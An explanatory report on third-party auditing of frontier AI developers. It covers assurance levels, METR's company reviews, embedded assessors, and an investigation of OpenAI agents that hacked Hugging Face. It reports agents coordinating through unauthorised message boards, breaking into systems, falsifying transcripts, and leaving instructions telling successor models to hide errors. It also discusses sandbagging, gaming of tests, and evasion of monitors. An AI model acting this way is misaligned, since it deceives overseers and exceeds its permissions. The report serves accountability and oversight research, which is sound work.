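Brundage and colleagues published their four-step scale in January 2026, alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its founder, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who argues that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) put it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a nonprofit think tank trying to work out how to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which are obvious candidates to carry out the audits it recommends, so these co-authors have an interest in the demand for audits.

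The scale runs from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). Each level adds to the access given at the previous one.

| Level and duration | What the assessor can see | How the assessor checks | Assumption about the developer | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an interface; a few internal documents; company attestations about training | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; some red teaming; interviews with key staff | What it states is largely true | In three weeks, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
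| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; compute records; records of safety decisions | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red teaming; interviews across departments | It is not actively deceiving the assessor, and the sampled areas are typical | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rules for this model |
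| AAL-3, high: several years | All models, including weights; training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring; compute accounting; reviewing major decisions as they happen | It has not corrupted the monitoring or colluded with others | There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records of the whole infrastructure; data centres | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; checks on the chips themselves | It may try hard to cheat, with large resources | The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion |

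An AAL-1 assessor relies heavily on company attestations, which are formal statements by the developer that a given fact is true. The assessor can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests and obvious conflicts between a company's policies and its documents, but would probably not notice if staff ignored a policy in practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first AAL-1 audits.

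At AAL-2, the assessor relies mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Their work includes checking the company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. They also compare the model they tested with the one customers use, for example by looking for statistical patterns in the outputs that identify a particular model. These checks should expose sloppy practices and cherry-picked results, but they would not expose a well-hidden system or a long-running effort to conceal something.

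An AAL-3 assessor may examine any part of the company and should be able to find most concealment. But the company might have compromised the monitoring itself, so someone who believed it would take any chance to cheat couldn't rely on the result when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for that person, and Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from the verification of arms control treaties because accountants have no established level called "very high assurance". Even at AAL-4, assessors could miss a completely new way of evading the checks.

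The independence rules also get stricter at each level. At AAL-1, a single organisation that discloses its conflicts of interest can do the audit. AAL-2 requires accredited assessors and a waiting period for people who move between the developer and the assessor. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must fund the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement.

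Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as companies that in the past year have had a system within three months of the best. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year.

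### One claim at each level

Take the claim that staff used no unreleased model before it had gone through safety testing. The assessor first has to fix its wording, since safety testing is itself a use of the model inside the company. A workable version might be: "Between January and June, staff ran no unreleased model for any purpose other than testing until it had completed the tests in our safety framework." If the assessor found no exceptions, they could write something like this:

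- **AAL-1:** "The company told us that it finished testing Model A on 3 March and that staff began using it on 10 March. The documents we saw agree with this." The assessor examined one system, so they can't support the claim about the company's other models.
- **AAL-2:** "For all five models we sampled, test records and server logs show that testing came first. Staff in four departments described the same practice." Staff could still have used a sixth model early, and the assessor would not know about a model that the company had hidden.
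- **AAL-3:** "We had access to records of every known model throughout the period, and accounted for the company's computing power down to an agreed amount. We found no early use." This would be wrong if someone had tampered with the monitoring, or if the early use was too small to show up.
- **AAL-4:** "We found no early use, and our checks would very probably have exposed it even if the company had tried to hide it."

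The gap between AAL-3 and AAL-4 matters more for this claim than for many others. At AAL-3, compute accounting should reveal a large hidden training run, but it could miss a few engineers trying out an untested model for an afternoon, because that uses very little computation. Brundage and colleagues expect assessors to detect relatively small hidden jobs only at AAL-4. Both levels also depend on monitoring while the work happens, so a company can't reach either one retroactively for a period that wasn't monitored.

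By contrast, one reliable log entry from February showing that an engineer used Model A to write code before its tests were complete would contradict the claim at any assurance level. An AAL-1 assessor's report of a violation can therefore deserve more confidence than an AAL-3 assessor's report that there were none.

### What each step exposes

At AAL-1, the assessor sees unreleased versions of a model, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and how it behaves with its safety filters off. If this information leaked, competitors would learn about upcoming releases and attackers might learn how to get around the filters. The model's weights couldn't leak through the assessor, who never has access to them.

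AAL-2 adds compute records, samples of training logs and data, and an account of past incidents. A competitor might work out parts of the training method from the logs, and the training data may contain personal information. The safety case is also sensitive, because its explanation of why the safeguards work may show where they are weakest.

The jump to AAL-3 is the largest, because the assessor gets access to the weights, the design of every model and all the training data. The assessor also reads staff messages about safety, which may be more embarrassing than anything in the formal documents. At AAL-4, assessors inspect buildings and chips and see how the running systems are set up. That information would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and Brundage and colleagues expect some assessors may need security clearances.

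More people also see the material as the level rises, since AAL-3 involves many subcontractors and AAL-4 several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" studies confidential files in an isolated environment and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. A developer could also divide the material so that the people who study its weights never see its compute records. No single person could then leak everything, but the lead assessor would have to draw conclusions from evidence they had only partly seen.

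### Matching the level to the stakes

More assurance costs more money and exposes more secrets, so it makes sense only where a wrong conclusion would be expensive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a claim is false, and that moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 cuts the chance of missing a false claim from 60% to 20%. The deeper audit has a 4% chance of catching a false claim that the lighter one would have missed. If it costs an extra $500,000, it pays for itself if missing a false claim would do more than $12.5 million of damage. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, but the calculation shows why different purposes call for different levels.

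Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave most of these choices open. Their descriptions of the levels still suggest how different readers might choose:

- **Public trust.** AAL-1 gives people who use a chatbot more than the company's word about that product. It tells them little about how the company handles its other models, for which they would need at least AAL-2.
- **Insurance.** Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI because they can't estimate the risk. An insurer that covers one product might accept AAL-1 and charge more for the remaining uncertainty. One that covers a developer's whole business would need evidence about the whole company.
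- **Regulation and public purchasing.** A government could require a particular level before it buys AI for hospitals or the armed forces, and legislators could do the same where the law requires an audit. Brundage and colleagues favour especially strong requirements in such high-stakes areas.
- **Agreements between rivals.** If two companies or two countries agree to limit training, each gains an advantage by cheating and knows that the other does too. Neither can assume that the other is honest, as AAL-1 and AAL-2 assessors do. Brundage and colleagues have AAL-4 in mind for cooperation between the United States and China.

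Accountants apply the same reasoning. The IAASB accepts that anything less than reasonable assurance may not be meaningful to readers if a wrong conclusion would have severe consequences for them.

Time can matter as much as money. A developer that wants to release a model in a month can't wait for an AAL-2 audit, which takes months at the least. An assessor could instead review the things that change slowly, such as who has the power to stop a release, once or twice a year, and then check only the new model before its release.

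### Why the top two levels are not ready

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year if developers and assessors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on significant investment starting soon.

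One obstacle to reaching the higher levels is that assessors must be confident that nobody has left out anything important, and even small omissions can have large consequences. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Assessors can look for large omissions by accounting for the company's computing power, but this requires records and tools that are still immature. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers, which requires no new technology.

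Assessors also have to keep the evidence up to date. A company can change a model's instructions, filters or tools at any time, so a correct conclusion can become wrong within days. For AAL-3, assessors need automated systems that detect such changes and trigger a new check. No one has settled how big a change must be before the old conclusion is no longer valid.

Secrecy is the remaining obstacle. Cryptography and secure chips could in principle let assessors check some sensitive records without seeing them, but Trask and colleagues' trial with a Google model covered only one task, running private test questions.

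Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to start AAL-3 pilots without waiting for all of this. Carefully vetted people could do some of the work by hand, although this would be hard to scale to a whole industry.

### Criticisms of the scale

Readers may take a result at a low assurance level as proof that nothing is wrong. Financial auditors have long struggled with this "expectations gap", because much of the public believes that an audit guarantees there was no fraud. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its level, what it left out and its assumptions, and that the result lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. That should help people who read the report, but many will see only a headline or a press release.

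The paper makes this worse by calling AAL-1 an audit, though it acknowledges that such work would not qualify as one under some standards in other fields. Accountants keep the word "audit" for reasonable assurance on financial statements and call the lighter version a review. Calling AAL-1 a review would alert readers to its lower level of assurance, with no downside.

A single level can also hide differences within an assessment. For example, METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four developers' internal models, more than the single system AAL-1 covers. But AAL-2 has many other conditions, including interviews across departments, samples of training logs and compute records, and an assessment could meet only some of them. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches and want an oversight body to define them more rigorously. Until then, an assessor could report access,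 duration and independence separately, so that readers can see when an assessment had strong access but weak independence.

A developer may also behave well only while the assessors are there. A three-week check is easy to prepare for, much like a SOC 2 report that covers a single date. The company could delay a risky internal project until the assessors leave, or show them a better-protected version of the model than the one customers get. At AAL-2, the assessor would compare the two versions and stay long enough to make the deception harder to sustain. The higher levels add continuous monitoring and, at AAL-4, surprise inspections. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They conclude that auditors should either state openly that they don't cover some kinds of deception or get unusually deep access. At the two levels they recommend for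 now, a determined company could still change its behaviour for the assessors.

The model itself may also mislead assessors, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. At AAL-1, assessors have little more than the model's answers and written reasoning to examine. At AAL-2, they can also look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity, but Brundage and colleagues still class it as difficult to detect.

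Another objection is that assessors have few good standards to judge practices against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no detailed and generally accepted criteria, and that developers' claims about their safeguards are often vague. Under IAASB's rules, an accountant who lacks suitable criteria for a whole subject can still give assurance on the parts that have them. For AI, this favours narrow factual claims, such as whether testing came before use, over judgments about whether the testing was good enough.

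For now, Brundage and colleagues would draw on laws, industry practice and companies' own commitments. They also propose a body to set standards, inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Giving such a body real powers would take legislation, which they accept may be slow.

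There are also very few assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues think the field could grow fast enough to provide the lower levels of assurance widely, partly by training academics to do some of the work. They think it could not immediately provide the highest levels to every developer.

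Those few assessors depend on the companies they assess. Most developers can refuse access next time, so even an unpaid assessor has a reason to soften a harsh finding. Payment adds to the pressure. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy.

In other fields, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15% of their fees as a possible threat to their independence. To stay within 10%, an assessor would need at least ten clients paying equal fees, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to pay for an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that assessors could also take on other kinds of clients.

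They would prefer that developers not pay their own assessors, and want to see progress on this by the end of 2026. The money could come from insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work. AAL-3 rules out payment by the developer, so it needs one of these funding arrangements as well as better technology.

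## Company-wide reviews with private reports and approved public summaries

Developers will sometimes show an assessor confidential records. The assessor can then write a private report for the developer with the full evidence, and a public report with the assessor's conclusions and only those confidential details the developer has cleared for release. METR did this for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

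A company-wide review also covers models that only the developer's staff can use. METR intends to repeat its review periodically, whether or not a company has just released something. An agent working inside a company can do damage months before the model is released to customers, or even if it never is.

### From the agreement to the public report

The process has five steps:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on the questions, the period, and what the developer may remove from the public report.
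2. The developer answers the assessor's questions and gives access to its models.
3. The assessor tests the models, weighs the answers and writes the private report.
4. The developer decides which confidential details from the private report the assessor may publish.
5. The assessor writes the public report and, if the agreement allows, states whether anything important is missing.

Readers lose most at the fourth step. Suppose a private report contained these findings:

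| Private report | Wording the developer clears | What readers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's monitor read 70% of agent sessions in March | One company's monitor missed a substantial share of sessions | Which company, and how large the gap was |
| The monitor does not cover the servers where Company A trains new models | Coverage was weaker on some research systems | That the gap was in the riskiest place |
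| Two engineers knew about the gap in January | Nothing | That the company was slow to act |

The developer gets all three findings and can fix the problem, while the public gets a true but vague account. The last omission protects only the company's reputation.

### What four companies showed METR

METR's assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving.

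METR could check the information about capabilities by testing the models itself, but it had to trust that no company was holding back a more capable model. It learned how companies used and monitored AI internally from what they told it and from published documents, which are much weaker evidence than a test.

Anthropic was a partial exception. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had started that project separately, and METR included the results in its assessment. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, later ran a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring and published the results in October.

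METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could start one that would survive serious efforts to shut it down.

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability" and called for clearer standards on what companies must show the assessor and the public. Without such standards, even an assessor that reports honestly may have no way of knowing how much it was not shown.

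### Clearance, silent exit and pooling

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which some companies had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval.

The companies could, however, remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it described as a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. The public version could therefore be missing many details even though METR stated that no other important information was missing.

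METR also admitted that, because it needed good relationships with the companies, it objected to relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is a fair description of a voluntary review, though METR deserves credit for publishing the facts behind the criticism.

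A company could also leave the pilot without any announcement at any time before it first approved the release of non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. A company with bad results has the most reason to leave, so the companies that remain may look better than the industry as a whole.

Pooling findings from the four companies further protected each one's confidentiality, because METR could report a practice without naming the company. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. But with only four companies, readers can sometimes work out which one is meant. For example, if METR reported that one company lacked a certain safeguard, and the other three had already described theirs in public, readers could identify the fourth. The participating companies would need less information to do this, because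 each can rule itself out.

Pooling makes it easier for companies to give candid answers, but it also reduces the pressure on them to improve. A customer who reads that one of four companies has weak monitoring doesn't know which one to question, and each can let people assume it is one of the others. METR's aim in late 2025 was to assess risk across the industry, and pooled evidence suits that purpose. But pooled evidence can't verify a named developer's disclosure, because readers don't know whose practices it describes.

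### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

In another kind of review, the assessor checks the developer's own written argument that its models are safe enough. The documents all name the developer, so its results are not pooled with other developers' results. The assessor reads the unredacted version and then tells the public whether the redactions matter.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. METR (2025) received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare them. It also obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation.

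According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, METR judged the redactions justified and checked many of Anthropic's claims by interviewing an employee. An interview is weaker evidence than a log, but it requires someone with direct knowledge to repeat the claim and answer questions about it. Anthropic acknowledged that one problem had become clear only through METR's questions, and that the review had sped up some changes in its practices.

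When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considered whether Anthropic had labelled the redactions accurately and whether publishing the passages would have helped the public. It thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that some parts would have benefited from more analysis. Anthropic revised the report during the process, so METR published a review of each version and explained how the two reviews differed.

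Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026 exposed a gap in this approach. METR explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the section on automated research had no specific redactions for it to judge. METR relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had never put in the report, and it did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate.

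Readers can see marked redactions, but they can't tell when a developer has left evidence out entirely. A developer could avoid questions about redactions by writing the report without the sensitive evidence, so the assessor should also say whether a reader could reach the same conclusion from the public version alone.

The latest of these reviews are by METR, and each covers one section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR published one on 20 October, about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and one on 5 November, about automated research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods in the October review but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review, as thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling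 Policy v3* points out.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

An assessor can also investigate a single event. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated through a shared message board. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the attack, and they published 91 pages of analysis on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

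Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. OpenAI also chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards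 and the causes of the behaviour in training. The report therefore explains in detail what the agents did, but readers can't judge from it whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, including some from the first set. It selected these with a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, but learned from the larger set that it was the name of an agent.

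To find out how much was still missing, they randomly picked 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript that showed an agent writing each one. They estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that their data covered a bit over 90% of what agents did there.

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. It relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, and noticed no evidence to the contrary. The agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they acknowledged that they might have missed more skilful deception.

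Nobody could have read all the material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis and checked what they could. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which contained some errors. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expected that other errors remained.

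The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which may have made the behaviour sound more innocent than it was. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Analysing a sample of the same transcripts with another developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI could have done this without sharing the transcripts with a competitor by running a model with publicly available weights on its own servers.

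OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, so the authors paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Marking paraphrases is good practice for any redacted report because it lets readers see which words are original evidence.

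METR had argued before this investigation that a thorough one would need much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident and search the training data. The investigators couldn't run the main model in the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air accidents in the United States.

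### What the safeguards achieve

In all three kinds of review, the developer largely controlled both the evidence and the release of confidential details. An assessor in that position can reach a wrong conclusion because of the evidence the developer provided, or a correct one that nobody else can check because the developer withheld the supporting details from publication.

Even an honest developer may give assessors incomplete evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) reports that one internal setting had switched off the filters and the logging, and that about 133 million conversations took place in that time. Anthropic had not treated these platforms as a source of risk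 in its February Risk Report. An assessor who only read the company's report and asked questions about it would have had little chance of finding a problem the company had not yet found.

One safeguard is a reviewer's right to say that something has been withheld. METR used it in a November 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided internal data and interviews over about 11 weeks, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR telling readers that some of the findings that "most informed" its conclusions about risk were missing.

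Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. But the redactions removed the evidence the public most needed. In its statement, METR could only warn readers how much they were taking on trust.

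Anthropic gave METR codenames for unreleased models, such as "Model 2", so that METR could discuss them individually; these differ from the names its staff use, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to a German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

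A list like this is more useful than a general statement that nothing important is missing, because readers can judge the gaps for themselves. Sato, a METR employee, had earlier listed what OpenAI's review removed from a 2025 report, including some longer extracts of a model's reasoning, and said that none of the removals affected the conclusions. Assessors could routinely include such lists, giving the number of removals and the reason for each. Some entries would have to be vague, because even describing a redaction can reveal the secret.

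A second reader of the full version can catch selective or overly reassuring writing. METR reviews the full versions of Anthropic's risk reports. For the August report, Anthropic also gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal documents and asked it to judge the report's honesty. The model's review, which Anthropic published and called fair, described the report as mostly candid but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record allowed. It also noted that the report left out the most informative incident. Mythos 5 is hardly independent, since Anthropic trained it, but its review identified an omission that a check of marked redactions would have missed.

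A second reader adds less when both readers lack the same documents. Suppose each would overlook a misleading passage 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it only 16% of the time. But if the developer has withheld the document that shows why the passage is misleading, both may well miss it. A second reader should therefore be able to request documents that the first never saw. Each additional reader also gives secrets another place to leak from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

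Repeating a review makes some kinds of evasion harder. METR tentatively planned another industry-wide round for late 2026. The four companies' names are now public, so readers would notice if one dropped out, as they could not have in the first round. A returning assessor can also compare new answers with old ones and ask what happened to the problems in the last private report.

But the hope of being invited back also adds to the pressure on assessors to soften their findings. The outside investigators at OpenAI wrote that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. The commenter who wanted access like that of air accident investigators proposed requiring companies by law to submit to an investigation when an incident is severe enough.

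## Assessors placed inside the company: access and publication terms

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and had to ask for each set of records. Embedded assessors work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems, so they have time to follow up on what they find in the first records. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in assessors on these terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

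In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that embedded assessors should be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and speak directly to employees. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these assessors should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Each developer has therefore negotiated its own terms with each assessor, and the value of the pledges depends on those terms.

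### Why tests of the finished model come too late

Before 2026, outside assessors mostly tested models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes assessments that confirm or add evidence to the company's claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Assessors often received only the final checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in its training), shortly before release.

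Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Before release, when only the company's staff use it, a misaligned model could even tamper with its successor's training. OpenAI saw a mild version of this while training GPT-5.6 Sol, when the model began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

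Earlier checkpoints also help assessors evaluate models that can recognise tests. If a finished model behaves well in every test, training may have removed a bad tendency, or it may have taught the model to behave well when it detects a test. An assessor with earlier checkpoints can find when the behaviour improved and check whether the model's written reasoning began to mention tests at about the same time.

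The same records would show a competitor a lot about how the company trains its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes a person familiar with the negotiations as saying that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions.

### What Anthropic has put in place

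Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after the pledge. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of assessment over five years. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

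The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much closer to the pledge. Six METR employees have offices and laptops at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design, or architecture. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because assessors may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

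CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought much more control over publication, but that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

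Few other assessors will get these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

- **First tier:** assessors investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
- **Second tier:** assessors receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
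- **Third tier:** assessors get access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second tier. METR is the only one so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Readers of an outside review of Anthropic should therefore check its tier first. A favourable first-tier review is weak evidence because Anthropic could have blocked the publication of an unfavourable one.

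Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its regulator. The number of people also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could still check a few well-chosen claims thoroughly, provided their report makes clear how much they left unexamined.

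### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that each of the four assessors will get some of the internal resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs.

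| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Relevant code and data; training results, including available reasoning and rewards; intermediate checkpoints |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
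| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on the task) | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and fix unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems |

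METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, according to OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR and OpenAI had also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors but were still discussing its scope.

Goodfire's work is the least like verification. It will publish some findings, but it is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but it would then be badly placed to assess them because it would be judging its own work.

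Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out terms that differ considerably from each other and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and staff | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person | Six people |
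| Interviews | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | The listed terms mention none | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague |
| Grounds for refusing access | Technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because data is unfavourable | OpenAI decides on each request for more access | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
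| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Publication | Two reports, after OpenAI has removed confidential information | One report, which OpenAI sees first; nothing about internal-only models | No prior approval |
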